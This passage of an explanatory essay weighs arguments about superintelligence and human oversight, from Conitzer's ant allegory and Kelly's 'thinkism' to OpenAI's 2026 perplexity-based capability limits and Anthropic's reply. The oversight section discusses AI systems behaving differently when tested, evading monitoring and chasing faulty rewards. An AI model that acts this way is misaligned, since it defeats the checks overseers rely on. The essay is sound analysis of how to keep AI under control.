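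He tells the story through invented memoirs. In the first, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never study anything else, so they don't know what to do when a disease arrives. In another, the ants have made humans get strong satisfaction from killing anteaters, so humans farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies. The ants couldn't have predicted this, and nobody could explain to them what an anteater farm is.

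Restrictions prevent some of these disasters but also much of the help. Humans who may act only in ways that ants recognise can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but they can't develop an antifungal. Humans who must keep the anthill exactly as it is end up spreading through the galaxy to protect it, without ever asking whether the ants would like to live elsewhere. Finally, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, because an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature.

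Conitzer makes clear that the argument is conditional. If Deutsch is right, people are not in the ants' position, because somebody could explain the anteater farm to them. Conitzer doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that, and he points out that humans are unlikely to be near the limit of possible intelligence because they appeared very recently. Their recent appearance is a good reason to expect better minds, but it isn't evidence that those minds would have ideas humans could never follow.

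A weaker version of the problem doesn't require closed ideas. Someone in 1800 could not have said who should be allowed to read their genome. They could have formed an opinion after some lessons in biology, but a machine that had to act that afternoon would have had to guess what it would be. If AI creates new options faster than people can learn the concepts they need to choose between them, people will be in the ants' position for a while, even if they could eventually understand everything.

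### What thinking alone can't speed up

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing research and thinking about it, because the necessary data doesn't exist yet and has to come from experiments.

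A simple formula shows how much this matters. If thinking takes up a share f of a project's time, and a machine thinks s times faster than people, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to develop, with three spent on thinking and nine on laboratory work and trials, so f, the share of time spent thinking, is 0.25. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster would still need just over nine years, making the whole process only 1.33 times faster. In a field where thinking takes 99 per cent of the time, as it might in mathematics, the same machine would make the whole process about 91 times faster.

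Better judgement can save time that speed can't. If those nine years were spent testing three drugs one after another, for three years each, and only the last one worked, a researcher who tested it first would finish six years sooner. Simulations can also replace some experiments, but Genewein and colleagues note that organisms, economies and the weather are often too complex to simulate precisely enough.

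Ideas may also get harder to find. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If other fields are similar, an AI only somewhat better than people might soon run out of easy discoveries.

Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers are much easier to multiply. Human researchers take years to train, but a company could run about 20 times as many artificial ones within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the original cost after about 15 months. But that estimate includes rising investment. Counting only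 better hardware and algorithms, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and the same increase takes about 23 months.

Bloom's figure can even support the idea of an intelligence explosion. The number of researchers needed rose 18-fold over about 20 doublings, so each doubling took about 16 per cent more researchers than the last. If each doubling also let the same budget run twice as many artificial researchers, their number would grow much faster than the need for them. This calculation assumes that extra copies are as useful as extra people, although copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. It also leaves out the years it takes to build chip factories and the computing power that AI experiments use.

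The best evidence so far comes from AI research. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. After examining about 11 weeks of the company's internal data and interviewing staff, METR attributed much of the acceleration to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers, so a similar acceleration would be much harder to achieve in medicine.

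### Whether minds can be ranked

Kelly also thinks "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter overall. He thinks picturing intelligence as a ladder repeats the old mistake of ranking species from lower to higher, even though every living species has been evolving for equally long.

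Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar case more carefully. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and argue that any way of combining these abilities into one number is arbitrary. Suppose a mathematician scores 5 for proving theorems and 8 for choosing which problems to work on, while a machine scores 10 and 4. The machine has the higher average, 7 to 6.5, if both skills count equally, but the mathematician leads 7 to 6 if choosing problems counts double.

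This is a serious problem for anyone who places mice, humans and superintelligence on a single scale, but it doesn't rule superintelligence out. A machine that beat people at every task would rank above them however the tasks were weighted, and the usual definitions of superintelligence require nearly that. Kelly doubts that such a machine is possible because engineering always involves trade-offs, so specialised systems will outperform one that does everything. But a superintelligence would only need to beat people, who are also the product of trade-offs, and it could use specialised programs as tools.

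Rejecting the view that intelligence is a single ladder doesn't rule out ideas beyond human understanding. Kelly expects engineers to invent ways of thinking that exist nowhere in nature, and his list of possible minds includes one whose logic humans can't understand. He would call such a mind alien rather than superhuman, but people would find it just as hard to supervise.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make. KataGo, for example, beats every Go champion but can lose to a trick that an amateur would see through. They therefore warn that failing an easy test doesn't show that an AI is weak in general, or that it is safe. A brilliant result in one field is equally poor evidence of ability in others.

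### What people could still oversee

A better search strategy doesn't by itself put a machine beyond human oversight, because people can check many ideas they couldn't have found, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

A large number of copies is harder to oversee. Suppose people can review only 1 per cent of what a large group of AIs does, choosing at random. If the AIs take k harmful actions, the probability of reviewing at least one is

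1 − 0.99^k.

If people check a random 1 per cent of an AI's actions, they have about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 100 harmful actions, but only a 1 per cent chance of catching a single one. Random checks can therefore reveal bad habits but are unlikely to stop one disaster. Other AIs could review the remaining actions, preferably ones that aren't copies of the same model.

Some ideas can be judged only after many years. An AI might recommend a drug whose side effects take two decades to appear, or a way of training its own successors. Rather than wait, people could rely on the AI's record. If it had made 100 independent predictions and all had come true, they could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such predictions was below about 3 per cent. But those predictions would all be quick to check, and the AI might do worse on slower questions. It might also behave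 differently when it knows it is being tested. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested.

The hardest ideas to oversee would be those that are good or bad by a criterion people lack. Chemists would soon accept a new check for kidney damage, but if an AI rejected a drug for a reason it couldn't connect to anything they care about, they could only trust it or overrule it. This is the evaluation problem again, except that a wrong answer affects patients and not just a test score. It would be safer to approve only ideas that people can judge for themselves, but they would lose the good ideas they couldn't recognise, as with Conitzer's antifungal.

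### A limit on how far AI may exceed humans

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

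They suggested measuring progress towards these limits with a combination of perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and researchers also used it to test models on neuroscience results. Pachocki had argued for using it eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reports that on text the models hadn't seen, the logarithm of perplexity, also known as the loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent and GPT-4 about 40 per cent.

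Small changes in this number have accompanied large changes in ability. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76, or a typical probability of 47 per cent. Pachocki expects more major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. The Free Press Journal adds that OpenAI doesn't know what these abilities will be and may not be testing for them, so nobody can yet tell which limit would be low enough.

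Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of this measure: companies test on different data, the lowest possible loss is unknown, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its loss. Leaving out the gains from reasoning is a large omission. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

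Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's figures but argued that a limit on loss would not contain the risks, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, using an index of capability that Anthropic applies internally:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
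|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that limiting only that measure might lead them to use more reinforcement learning, where faulty rewards can teach agents to chase scores.

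Perplexity has two further drawbacks as a limit on superintelligence. It doesn't show where human ability lies, because people are worse at predicting the next token than even small language models, as Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022. It also stays the same whether a company runs one copy of a model or ten million, and however fast they run, so a limit on perplexity would not restrict the advantages that Hinton and Legg emphasise.

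Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the companies, and records of how much AI speeds up AI research. Those records would capture some of the effect of running many copies.

Even if people agreed on a measure, they would still have to decide how to enforce a limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release.

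Kaplan and Amodei also want companies to wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, and Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. That would give people time to study the model, but the time would help them catch up with its ideas only if they were capable of understanding them.
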